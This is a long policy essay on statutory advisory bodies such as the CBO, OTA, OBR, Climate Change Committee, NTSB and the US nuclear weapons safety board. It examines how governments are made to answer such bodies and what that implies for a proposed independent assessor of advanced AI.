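# Independent statutory advisory bodies with a government duty to respond as models for AI assessment

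## What a statutory adviser is and how governments are made to answer

A statutory advisory body is an organisation that a legislature creates by law to study a public question and publish its findings. Because its existence, tasks and powers are set by an act, a minister who dislikes its conclusions cannot abolish it alone. Unlike a regulator, it cannot give orders, ban a product, fine a company or set a tax. Its influence comes from analysis that people who hold those powers find hard to ignore.

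Three of these bodies are especially well known. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), set up by the US Congress in 1974, estimates the cost of proposed laws. Britain's Climate Change Committee, founded in 2008, advises on how fast the country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions and reports each year on progress. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which began work in 2010, forecasts the economy and the public finances. Other countries have similar bodies. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 fiscal councils, or independent watchdogs over public money, in operation at the end of 2024. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026), commissioned by Greenpeace International, compares nine climate councils. More recently, people concerned about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have proposed an AI assessor on the same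 legal footing.

### Why a government would bind itself

The usual explanation for why a government would pay for its own critic is what economists call the commitment problem. People can see today what they ought to do later, and also that they will be tempted to do something else when the time comes. Someone who has to get up at six puts the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. They can still switch it off and go back to bed, but they have to be awake enough to walk over to it first.

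Ministers face one such temptation when they make economic forecasts. A finance minister who assumes slightly faster growth can project more tax revenue and promise new programmes without proposing a tax to pay for them. If growth is slower than assumed, a successor may have to deal with the shortfall.

Governments also tend to delay. Elections come every four or five years, while the costs and benefits of climate policy stretch over decades, so governments have a reason to accept ambitious distant targets and then, as Averchenkova puts it, to delay or dilute the policies needed to meet them. The same thing happens with public spending. In *The icebergs ahead*, Freedman (2026) describes a British budget that avoided drama in the autumn of 2026 by leaving hard decisions for the following year. The OBR's forecast, which he calls "the one bit that governments can't control or leak in advance",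 gave readers clues to what ministers were putting off.

Self-imposed limits do not solve the problem on their own. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) compares countries' deficits and debts with the ceilings in their own fiscal rules. Between 2004 and 2024, deficits exceeded the limit 47 percent of the time and debts 44 percent. Some of those overruns were lawful, since many rules have escape clauses for emergencies or take effect only in a later year. Still, a limit is weak when a government polices itself, and an outside body makes the limit harder to break.

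Governments can also benefit from this constraint. Lenders are more likely to believe a budget, and investors a climate target, if someone outside the cabinet will say publicly when it is off track. George Osborne, the Chancellor who founded the OBR, gave a committee of MPs a veto over who runs it so that nobody could question its independence, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). A less high-minded motive is that ministers who already want an unpopular measure can point to an independent body that recommends it.

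It is harder to establish that outside scrutiny improves forecasts. The OECD's slide deck *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) cites three studies that link fiscal councils to smaller errors and less bias in government forecasts. The councils could plausibly be the cause, but governments that want honest figures are probably also more likely to set one up, and the two effects are hard to separate by comparing countries.

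### Six features of an advisory body

Six features are enough to describe any body of this kind: its mandate, how its leaders are appointed and removed, its budget, its access to information, its right to publish, and what the government must do with its advice. Later sections use this list, most of which matches the headings the OECD used to describe national fiscal bodies in *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions and Case Studies* (2016).

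A body's mandate is the task the law gives it. The OBR's is "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* recommend that a council also be free to start work on its own initiative. This matters because ministers rarely commission work on questions that are awkward for them. The law can also limit how far ministers may steer the body. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, they may give the Climate Change Committee guidance, and even directions that it must obey, but section 42 bars them from directing the content of its advice or reports.

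The OECD favours choosing leaders for technical competence and without party involvement, giving them terms that ideally outlast the electoral cycle, and writing the grounds for dismissal into law. In Britain the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that examines the finance ministry, must consent before the government appoints or dismisses any of the OBR's three leaders. Weaker arrangements can hurt a body even when its members are good. According to Averchenkova, critics in Ireland objected to climate council seats that came automatically with other posts, including one representing agriculture, while critics in New Zealand objected that a single party had nominated a large share of the members. In both countries they complained that the council looked too close to the interests it was meant to judge, not that its members lacked competence.

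Governments can also control an advisory body, less visibly, through its budget. The Treasury gives the OBR a rolling allocation covering at least the next three years. Ministers may give the Climate Change Committee grants "of such amount" and on such conditions as they think fit. Averchenkova describes the Committee's funding as protected by statute, but the section of the Act on grants sets no minimum. Staff numbers also vary widely. Her table lists about 65 staff for the British committee and about three for its German counterpart.

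A watchdog usually knows less than the department it watches, even if it has a large staff, so access to information matters. By law, the OBR can see any government information it reasonably needs and can require the officials who hold it to explain it. The part of the Climate Change Act on the Committee's functions and powers lets it gather information and commission research, but doesn't give it a similar right to demand papers.

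The Climate Change Committee must publish its advice on emissions limits as soon as is reasonably practicable after giving it to the minister. In most years it must also put its progress report before Parliament by 30 June, a legal deadline that stops a government from holding back bad news until a convenient time.

A body can be strong on some of these features and weak on others. The OECD (2025) used its own principles to assess a bill that would put Northern Ireland's fiscal council into law. It found the bill well aligned with ten principles, partly aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The bill was strong on functions, publication and access to information.

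### Four ways of making a government take notice

The greatest differences concern what a government must do once it has the analysis. Four terms cover the main arrangements.

A *reply duty* is a legal obligation to answer a report in public, usually by a deadline, but not to agree with it. Under section 37 of the Climate Change Act, the minister must give Parliament a response to the points in that year's progress report by 15 October. The minister may reject every recommendation, as long as the response deals with the points.

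*Comply or explain* means that the government must either follow the advice or publish its reasons for departing from it. The *Climate Change Act 2008* applies this rule to carbon budgets, the legal limits on British emissions over five-year periods. Under section 9, a minister who sets a budget at a different level from the Committee's recommendation must publish the reasons. In June 2026 ministers proposed the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, at the level the Committee had recommended, according to Westminster Brief's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), so they did not have to publish reasons.

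Under an *adoption rule*, the government uses the body's figures as its own official figures, or says why it does not. HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) adopts the OBR's forecasts as the official ones for the budget, while the government keeps the right to disagree and explain why to Parliament. The arrangement is rare. The Treasury Committee names only two other national institutions that produce their government's official fiscal forecasts, one in Belgium and one in the Netherlands. (The IMF paper uses "comply or explain" more broadly, and puts the British forecasting arrangement under that heading.)

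A *procedural rule* is a rule of the legislature under which an advisory body's figure affects what lawmakers may do. In the US Senate, if a bill is estimated to breach certain budget limits, any senator can raise an objection that takes 60 of the 100 votes to set aside. The estimate normally comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

Of the three bodies that writers often group together, only the Climate Change Committee is a precedent for a simple statutory duty to respond. The OBR works mainly through the adoption rule. The Treasury must also answer the OBR's annual report on the sustainability of the public finances within a year, but that obligation appears in the Charter, which the Treasury prepares. Neither the president nor any department has to answer the CBO's estimates.

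Some laws require governments to act as well as respond. Denmark's Climate Act of 2020 contains what Averchenkova calls a "duty to act". The Danish climate council assesses whether the country will probably reach its targets. The minister then makes a separate assessment and must present new measures if the targets seem unlikely to be met. Parliament examines both assessments and can demand that the government go further. Because the minister also makes an assessment, the council's finding is not automatically binding, but a minister who reaches a more optimistic conclusion has to defend it to parliament.

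Of the nine climate councils in Averchenkova's table, four advise governments that have a duty to respond, in Britain, France, Denmark and New Zealand. Ireland has an indirect duty that runs through a parliamentary committee, and Germany, Sweden, Finland and the European Union have none. Averchenkova contrasts the German council with those of Ireland and New Zealand, and attributes its limited influence to the missing duty. She may be right, but the German council also has only about three staff, compared with roughly 12 in Ireland and 80 in New Zealand, and a body that small might struggle for influence even if ministers had to respond.

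### A duty in statute and a convention

A government may also answer reports because it has said it will. Such a convention can look much like a legal duty from outside. British select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs or peers that examine government policy, illustrate the difference.

The British government has long undertaken to answer select committee reports within two months. The *Osmotherly Rules* (2014), which are guidance for civil servants, say departments "should aim" to meet that timetable. A department that needs longer should write to the committee to explain, and should take more than six months only in exceptional circumstances. None of this is law, and the UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the Joint Committee*, a procedural note about reports from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, states that "there is no obligation for the Government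 to respond". Yet the web page for the same committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says the government "has two months to respond", which a newcomer could easily mistake for a legal deadline.

Departments often reply late. In March 2022 the UK Parliament's Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons committees, complained to the government that lateness was getting worse and that some replies were "egregiously overdue". Four years later the Leader of the House of Lords, in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 that the government had not answered within the recommended time. Without the total number of reports, this count doesn't give a rate of failure, but 29 is too many to be isolated lapses.

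By comparison, section 37 requires the government to reply to the Climate Change Committee by 15 October. A minister who needs more time must make a formal order, which either House of Parliament can strike down, and a minister who misses the deadline without one has broken the law. The statute does not, however, ensure that the reply is good. Averchenkova points out that Parliament has no dedicated procedure for judging the reply or requiring further measures. That work falls to ordinary debates and select committees.

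A convention can also work. Austria's government responds to its fiscal council under a voluntary commitment, and a Council of the EU document describes its responses as regular and meaningful. But a later Austrian government could stop responding without any change in the law.

### What assessing advanced AI involves

Assessing advanced AI means testing models, forecasting what later models will be able to do, and judging the risk. In a test, or model evaluation, testers set a model tasks under controlled conditions and score the results. They might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or try to persuade it to do something its safeguards should make it refuse. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Forecasters then extend the trends in test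 scores, computing power and spending to estimate what models will do in a year or two, though they have a much shorter run of data than economists have. To judge risk, an assessor has to combine these findings with information about who can use the model, how well its safeguards hold, and how much damage a failure or an attack could cause. How much of that risk to accept is a political choice, and under the OECD's principles fiscal councils should avoid choices of that kind.

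The OBR has a right of access to government information, but an AI assessor needs models and test records that belong to private companies, sometimes before release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that "no report can keep pace with the accelerating change created by AI". The Climate Change Committee's timetable leaves three and a half months between a June report and an October reply, and in that time a company could replace the model that the report was about.

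## 1974–1995: Two analytical offices of the US Congress

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. It created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) two years later. Both offices had a statute and expert staff, and they generally laid out options without telling lawmakers which to choose. Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995, while the CBO has now operated for more than fifty years. Two cases are too few to prove much, but one obvious difference between these similar offices is that the rules of Congress depend on the CBO's figures and never depended on the OTA's reports.

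### The quarrel with Nixon

Members of Congress had complained for a decade that they relied on the executive branch for expertise. In the 1972 debate on the OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that it was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies" (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020).

The complaint became an open fight over money. The Constitution gives Congress the power to decide what the government spends, but President Richard Nixon refused to release large sums that Congress had approved, a practice known as impoundment. In 1972, for example, after Congress overrode his veto of a clean water bill, he had officials withhold $6 billion of the $11 billion available for its first two years. Nixon argued, with some justification, that Congress could not control its own spending. It passed spending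 bills one at a time without ever voting on the total, and it depended largely on the president's budget office for forecasts.

The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of July 1974 dealt with both sides of the quarrel. A president who wanted to cancel spending now had to ask Congress, and had to release the money if Congress did not agree within 45 days of session. Congress would adopt a yearly budget resolution with overall totals, and a new budget committee in each chamber would oversee the process. The CBO was to supply the numbers. It began on 24 February 1975, when its first director, the economist Alice Rivlin, took up her post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*.

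### The CBO's statute

The law governing the CBO is now a chapter of the United States Code, *Congressional Budget Office* (2024). The office's primary duty is to give the two budget committees the information they need. Helping other committees is its next priority, and any individual member can request figures it has already compiled. A separate part of the 1974 Act requires the office to estimate, as far as practicable, the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves.

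The CBO therefore has little choice about which bills to examine, and this protects it from accusations that it picks targets. It also takes on questions that a president would rather avoid. In January 2026 it published a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, about the cost of sending National Guard troops into American cities. *Transparency at CBO* (CBO, 2026) lists this request among many others.

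The CBO avoids policy recommendations, a practice that goes back to Rivlin. The statute does not forbid them, but it supports the practice by requiring the yearly report to the budget committees to discuss alternative ways of dividing money among programmes.

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the longest-serving senator of the majority party, appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office after considering the budget committees' recommendations. They must disregard candidates' party affiliation. The four-year term ends in January of the year before a presidential election, so it never expires as a new president takes office. One version of the 1974 bill would have set a six-year term and required both chambers to approve the choice, according to Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted*.

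The director has little protection from removal. Either chamber can dismiss the director by passing a resolution, and the statute lists no grounds for doing so. The leaders of Britain's OBR are better protected because the Treasury Committee can veto their dismissal. The law also sets no minimum for the CBO's budget. It authorises "such sums as may be necessary", and Congress decides the amount each year.

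The CBO's right to information is much stronger. Federal agencies must hand over any available material that the director considers necessary. Until 2024 they could refuse if disclosure would break a law, which gave reluctant departments grounds for objecting. An act of September 2024 removed that exception, on condition that the CBO keeps the material as confidential as the agency had to. Under the same act, a later law can narrow the right only if it refers to the provision explicitly. Lawmakers often restrict access to data without thinking of the CBO, and this clause prevents them from weakening its right by accident.

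The CBO sends every cost estimate to the bill's sponsor and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, and posts it online at about the same time, so a committee chair cannot withhold an unwelcome estimate. It also publishes computer code for many of its models and takes advice from outside panels of economists and health experts. Work on proposals that are not yet public stays confidential, so a senator can get an early figure and redesign a bill before anyone else sees it. Much of the CBO's influence probably occurs at this stage, where outsiders cannot measure it.

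### From an estimate to a vote

A cost estimate gains its force inside Congress, and an invented example shows how.

Suppose a Senate committee wants to expand federal grants to rural clinics. Earlier in the year, Congress adopted a budget resolution that set total spending and divided it among the committees. This committee received an allowance of $10 billion for new programmes.

Once the committee approves its bill, the CBO estimates the bill's cost relative to a baseline, which is a projection of the budget and the economy if current laws "generally remained unchanged" (CBO, *Frequently Asked Questions*). If clinics would receive $30 billion under existing law and $42 billion under the bill, the estimated cost, or score, is $12 billion. Conventional estimates like this one leave out interest on any extra borrowing. They also leave out any effect the bill might have on the size of the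 economy, and through it on tax revenue, as CBO (2026) explains in a working paper on the tax and spending act of July 2025.

The bill is now $2 billion over its allowance, but that does not stop it automatically. On the Senate floor, an opponent has to raise a point of order, a formal objection that the bill breaks a rule. The sponsor can then move to waive the rule, which takes 60 votes when all 100 seats are filled. If 57 senators vote for the waiver, the motion fails even though a clear majority wants the bill to go ahead. The presiding officer upholds the objection, and the Senate cannot continue with the bill as drafted. The sponsor has to win over three more senators or find $2 billion in savings, perhaps by starting the grants a year later or trimming another programme that the committee controls. In the House, a simple majority can set such objections aside, so the same estimate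 is less of an obstacle there.

This procedure treats the estimate as more exact than it is. The CBO describes its figures as the middle of a range of outcomes. The clinics bill might plausibly cost from $8 billion to $16 billion, a range that includes its $10 billion allowance, but the point of order depends only on the $12 billion midpoint. If the midpoint had been $9.9 billion, nobody could have raised the objection, even though the bill might still have cost more than its allowance. A rule like this needs a single number in the same units as the limit, which budget analysts can supply but analysts of a new technology usually can't.

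The CBO's estimate is not final, either. For most tax legislation, the CBO must use revenue estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff also work for Congress. More importantly, the United States Code provides that the budget committees "shall determine all estimates" used for points of order. They normally adopt the CBO's figure. But in the Senate, where the chair acts for the committee, the chair could advise the presiding officer that the clinics bill costs $9 billion, and the objection would fail.

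A change of baseline can have the same effect. Renewing an expiring tax cut costs money under a current-law baseline, in which the tax cut ends, but costs nothing under a baseline that assumes the tax cut continues, which Senate Republicans adopted in 2025. The CBO's figures therefore constrain the majority only as long as the majority uses them. The CBO can still publish its own estimate next to the substitute, and the majority can override it only in public.

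### The CBO's forecasting record

Congress has more reason to give one office's numbers this role if they are accurate. The CBO checks its budget projections after every fiscal year. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection for 2025 was 6 percent too low for revenue and 2 percent too low for spending. Since 1983, its average error, regardless of direction, has been about 6 percent for revenue and 3 percent for spending. The two errors for 2025 partly offset each other, leaving the deficit $214 billion smaller than projected. That error equals 0.7 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), compared with a long-run average of 1.1 percent.

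The errors behind these averages vary widely across the budget. The CBO's projections of Social Security pensions are typically off by 1 percent, and its projections of corporate income tax by 18 percent.

Tariffs account for about a third of the revenue error for 2025. The CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion because the new administration raised tariffs after taking office in January. The CBO does not try to predict policies that an administration has not officially announced. Excluding customs duties reduces the error in the deficit projection to 0.3 percent of GDP.

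Errors of this size are easier to judge when compared with other forecasters' errors over the same years. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO, 2023) compares CBO's economic forecasts with those of successive administrations and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table gives the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, in two-year forecasts from the early 1980s to 2021.

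| Average error, in percentage points | CBO | Administration | Private forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of real output | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Interest rate on 10-year Treasury notes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The differences are small, and most could be due to chance. The CBO ran statistical tests on 20 comparisons of its forecasts with the administration's. It was significantly more accurate in four and never significantly less accurate. In 16 comparisons with the private forecasters, each side was significantly more accurate once. All of them tended to make similar errors, missing the same recessions and the same long fall in interest rates.

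Over five years, administrations overestimated economic growth by an average of 0.5 percentage points a year, compared with 0.2 for the CBO and 0.1 for the private forecasters. Administrations benefit from optimistic revenue figures, so they might be expected to err in this direction. Another, more innocent explanation is that an administration assumes Congress will pass the president's budget, while the law requires the CBO to assume that current law continues, so their forecasts are partly based on different policies. Early in 2009, for example, many private forecasters already expected a large stimulus package, which Congress passed soon afterwards, but the CBO could not include it in its forecast. On interest rates, the administrations' forecasts were less biased than the CBO's.

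The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that an office working for the legislature can forecast about as well as private professionals and at least as well as the president's staff. It does not show what administrations would have forecast if the CBO had not existed. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, publishes its own comparison of past errors with the CBO's, and a forecaster who expects such scrutiny may be more careful. CBO (2025) has since added the Survey of Professional Forecasters as a benchmark.

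None of these figures directly measures the accuracy of the cost estimates on which points of order depend. Those estimates are harder to check, because once a bill becomes law nobody can observe what the budget would have been without it. In its yearly reviews, the CBO adjusts the old projection for laws passed in the meantime, using the estimates it made at the time, and then measures the remaining error. A bad cost estimate therefore affects the total error, but the reviews do not separate its effect from those of other errors.

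Critics focus on this gap. In *Scoring the Score Keepers*, the advocacy group OpenTheBooks accepts that the routine forecasts have been generally reliable but argues that cost estimates for expensive landmark laws were far off, citing the 2009 stimulus, the Obama health care law and the Inflation Reduction Act. The costs of large new programmes are probably harder to estimate, because analysts have no past spending to extrapolate from. But three laws chosen to illustrate big misses can't establish an error rate for all the CBO's estimates, and the office's own reviews don't provide one.

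### The Office of Technology Assessment

On paper, the OTA was at least as well protected as the CBO. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its governing board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years. By majority vote it could compel witnesses to appear and produce documents, a power missing from the CBO's statute. Federal agencies had to supply information on request, and a council made up mostly of outside experts advised the board. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute barred the OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it had to work from other people's evidence. This restriction matters for anyone considering the OTA as a model for testing AI systems.

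Committee chairs requested most kinds of study, sometimes on behalf of the minority party. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board. Staff then brought in contractors and panels of experts, and sent drafts out for review. A full assessment often took 18 months or more. It set out the options and the arguments for each, without recommending one.

Over two decades the OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. The office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* introduces its online archive, which runs to more than 100,000 pages. The OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, and the law capped its permanent staff at 143 in its last decade. Other countries copied the OTA model.

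Many members admired these reports, but no procedure required anyone to use them. A bill could pass whether or not the OTA had studied its subject, and a committee that received an inconvenient assessment could ignore it.

In January 1995 Republicans took control of both chambers, having promised smaller government, and their leaders decided to start with Congress's own budget. The spending bill that reached the House floor in June contained no money for the OTA. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, proposed to save most of it by cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The House backed his wording by 228 votes to 201, but then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213, amid protests that the leadership had closed the vote while two members were still trying to vote. House leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the proposal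 passed by 220 to 204. This account comes from the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar rescue, as AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported the next day. A conference committee of senators and representatives, which reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill, then chose to end the funding. According to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from COSSA, an association of social science organisations, the committee agreed with Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, that the OTA was "a luxury" the country could no longer afford.

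### Why Congress closed it

Partisanship is the most familiar explanation. Conservatives had distrusted the OTA since at least 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies followed the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy. The dispute worsened in 1984, after the physicist Ashton Carter expressed doubts about President Reagan's planned ballistic missile shield in a study for the office. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said that the technology would not work as claimed and that the OTA had simply reported this.

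Party control certainly affected the timing, but the votes did not follow party lines very closely. Republicans such as Houghton, Orrin Hatch and Henry Hyde wanted to keep the work going, and the colleague who called it a luxury was a Democrat. The same Heritage paper that attacked the missile study also described the OTA's quality controls as "careful and complete". The OTA also had a structural weakness, because Democrats had held the House throughout its life and so every House committee chair who commissioned its studies was a Democrat. Even a neutral report could look partisan if only one party's chairs had chosen the question. The CBO has some protection from that suspicion because it must estimate the cost of nearly every committee-approved bill, whoever wrote it.

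Other critics thought the OTA too slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived "well after the decisions had been made". Its defenders replied that staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice during the long studies. That is fair, but Congress was mainly paying for the reports, and an 18-month study took up most of a two-year Congress. No vote had to wait for an OTA report, whereas the CBO is under pressure to be quick because its estimates are due when bills reach the floor.

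The OTA cost $22 million, a little over one percent of the $1.7 billion in the House version of the bill that funds Congress, so cost explains less of its closure than it seems to. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill, was open about the symbolism and spoke of "showing the American people that we can downsize". He also argued that the OTA duplicated work done elsewhere in Congress, though he acknowledged its "invaluable service". Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had raised the same doubt about duplication in 1979.

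The remaining explanation is that committees could carry on as before without the OTA, whereas abolishing the CBO would have forced lawmakers to find another source of figures for their own budget rules. This fits the same Congress's decision to give the CBO more work. A law enacted in March 1995, three months before the House voted on the OTA, required the CBO to analyse the burdens that federal bills place on states and private businesses. Lawmakers looking for cuts evidently saw the CBO as useful to their own programme and the OTA as an extra.

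But the Congressional Research Service doesn't fit this theory well, because it also has no procedural role and it survived. It answers questions from every member's office, often within days, while the OTA worked mainly for committee chairs and its own board. An advisory office may be able to survive without a formal role if enough legislators would personally miss it. The OTA had neither a formal role nor that broad support, so its case alone can't show which would have saved it.

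Congress never repealed the OTA's statute, so the office still exists in law with all its powers, though it has no money or staff. A statute can protect an advisory body from a minister, but it gives very little protection from the legislature that sets its budget each year.

### Attempts to revive it

Congress could restart the OTA by funding it and appointing a new board, because the law is still in force. Several members have tried. In 2004 Holt proposed to rebuild some of its capacity and lost by 252 votes to 115, according to AIP (2004). His 2014 request for only $2.5 million failed by 248 to 164, with most Republicans against and most Democrats in favour, according to io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*. In 2018 the House blocked another proposal by 217 to 195, as FedScoop's *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House*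 reported. In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million, but the final spending act left it out.

Opponents reply that other offices have taken over the work. The main one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It began assessing technologies in 2002 and opened a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. Between 2002 and April 2020 it published 16 technology assessments. The OTA's total of 750 includes many shorter papers, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the GAO plainly worked on a smaller scale in those years. The National Academies, a network of scientific societies that advises the government, also study technical questions for Congress. But they usually try to agree on a recommendation, and many legislators would rather have a list of options.

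In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, a separate body of experts on government, to examine whether Congress needed more scientific advice. The reviewers recommended expanding the existing offices and adding a small office under a science adviser. They did not evaluate reviving the OTA. One panel member, Michael McCord, explained that Congress had declined to bring the OTA back for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether Congress would sustain a new one.

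They also found that Congress had become less able to use the advice it already received. Committees had 38 percent fewer staff in 2015 than in 1981, and staff in members' offices were spending more of their time on letters and emails from constituents. A revived OTA would send its reports to the same overstretched staff.

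## 1974–1988: US safety boards that must be answered by a deadline

No official ever had to answer an OTA report, but at about the same time Congress began requiring the government to answer recommendations on transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, derailments and similar disasters and recommends ways to prevent the next one, but it cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations. In 1974 Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation and required the Secretary of Transportation to respond to its recommendations in writing. In 1988 Congress gave a similar right to a reply to a new board overseeing safety at nuclear weapons sites, where much of the evidence is secret.

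### Ninety days to answer the accident investigators

Under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days from receiving an NTSB recommendation to send a formal written response. The Secretary can accept the recommendation in full, accept it in part, or refuse it. Acceptance must include a proposed timetable, and refusal must include detailed reasons. The board posts both the recommendation and the response in a free public database. This duty comes close to "comply or explain", and the board can trigger it at any time by sending a recommendation. The British government has only slightly longer to answer the Climate Change Committee's progress report, but a problem the Committee finds in July may have to wait for the next June's report before any deadline applies.

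A positive answer means only that the department intends to "carry out procedures to adopt" the recommendation. If the board recommends a new warning device in airliners, for example, the Secretary can satisfy the duty by replying on day 89 that the department will start drafting a rule and attaching a timetable, even if the rule then takes six years. In 2010 Congress added a yearly report on airline safety, in which the Secretary must list accepted recommendations that the department has not completed and explain any missed dates.

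Other laws suggest that the basic duty was sometimes too weak. In December 2002 Congress ordered the Secretary and the officials in charge of pipeline safety to "fully comply" with section 1135. That section was already in force, so answers had probably been slow. A year later Congress required reports every two years, until 2008 at the latest, on open recommendations about 15-passenger vans, railway crossings and medical certificates for commercial drivers.

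The NTSB also rates each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and eventually closes the recommendation. A new recommendation has the status "Open—Await Response" until the recipient supplies enough information for the board to judge the action taken or planned, according to NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. The board asks for responses to urgent recommendations within 30 days, although section 1135 sets no shorter deadline for them.

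The share of recommendations that the board closes as acceptable is a poor measure of how well the reply duty works. It combines the Secretary's answers with those of airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which section 1135 does not cover. It also gives a reminder to inspectors the same weight as an expensive new signalling system, and a change that took fifteen years the same weight as one that took six months. The board writes the recommendations itself, so it could raise the share by asking for less.

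The pace of adoption seems to depend heavily on the department's own priorities. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) presents 2010 as the department's best year in at least five for completing NTSB recommendations. The 90-day rule had not changed, so it cannot explain the improvement. Some problems also persist for years. In its written answer to the NTSB's 2016 "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements, the department noted that four issue areas overlapped with the lists of the previous two years, including accidents caused by fatigue and the protection of vehicle occupants.

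### A board for the weapons plants

During the Cold War, the US government shielded its nuclear weapons plants from independent oversight to maximise production. Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). As the Cold War ended, revelations of reckless operations led to reforms, including the creation of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The Energy Secretary both operates these sites and regulates their safety, so the board provides an outside check.

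The board's statute, reprinted by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023), allows it up to 130 staff and gives it unusually strong investigative powers. It can station inspectors at the sites, issue subpoenas and impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. But it cannot stop work. For example, it must review the design of every new facility, but its objections cannot delay construction.

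The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure, and several steps involve publication in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The board sends the Secretary a draft | At least 30 days before the final version |
| The Secretary may comment on the draft | 30 days, or longer if the board agrees |
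| The board publishes the final recommendation | "Promptly" after the Secretary receives it |
| The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or part | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 if the board agrees |
| After any rejection, the board reaffirms or revises its advice | None |
| The Secretary makes a final decision, then publishes it and reports it to Congress with reasons | 30 days for the decision |
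| The Secretary sends the board a plan for the parts accepted | 90 days from publication of the final decision, plus 45 if the Secretary explains the delay to Congress |
| The department completes the plan | One year, or a report to Congress explaining the delay |

If the Energy Secretary disputes a recommendation and uses all the standard time, the final decision comes 75 days after publication, plus however long the board takes to reconsider. To reject a recommendation, the Energy Secretary must refuse it twice and defend the second refusal to six congressional committees, while the Transportation Secretary has to give reasons only once. The Energy Secretary can still refuse, or can accept the recommendation and later report that it is impracticable because of the budget or the required size of the weapons stockpile.

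### Urgent threats and secret evidence

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it skips the draft and sends its recommendation to the President as well as the Energy Secretary, with a copy to the Defense Secretary. The Energy Secretary advises the President, who decides whether to accept it. The board must promptly publish the recommendation and send it to the committees, and the President must promptly tell the committees the decision and the reasons. The law sets no number of days for the President's decision, so the emergency procedure has a looser deadline than the ordinary one.

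Classified material need not be published, but the Secretary must still accept or reject a secret recommendation and report the final decision on a disputed one to the committees. The board can demand classified information in the Secretary's reports, but may not disclose it. An AI assessor with dangerous test results would need a similar arrangement, although only the committees can judge whether a secret answer is adequate. The 45 days also run from publication in the Federal Register, and the law gives no other starting date for a recommendation that is entirely secret.

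### What happened to Recommendation 2020-1

In 2020 the board issued Recommendation 2020-1, on the Department of Energy's nuclear safety requirements, and the department accepted only part of it. The board reaffirmed the recommendation with revisions on 1 June 2021, acknowledging that the department had meanwhile finished updating its main nuclear safety regulation. According to a department notice, the Secretary accepted it on 8 September, 99 days after the reaffirmation, although the law allows only 30. The department sent Congress its report on the decision in October (Department of Energy, 2021).

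The second round may have helped turn a partial acceptance into a full one, but the board had also changed several of its demands, and a new administration had taken office in January 2021.

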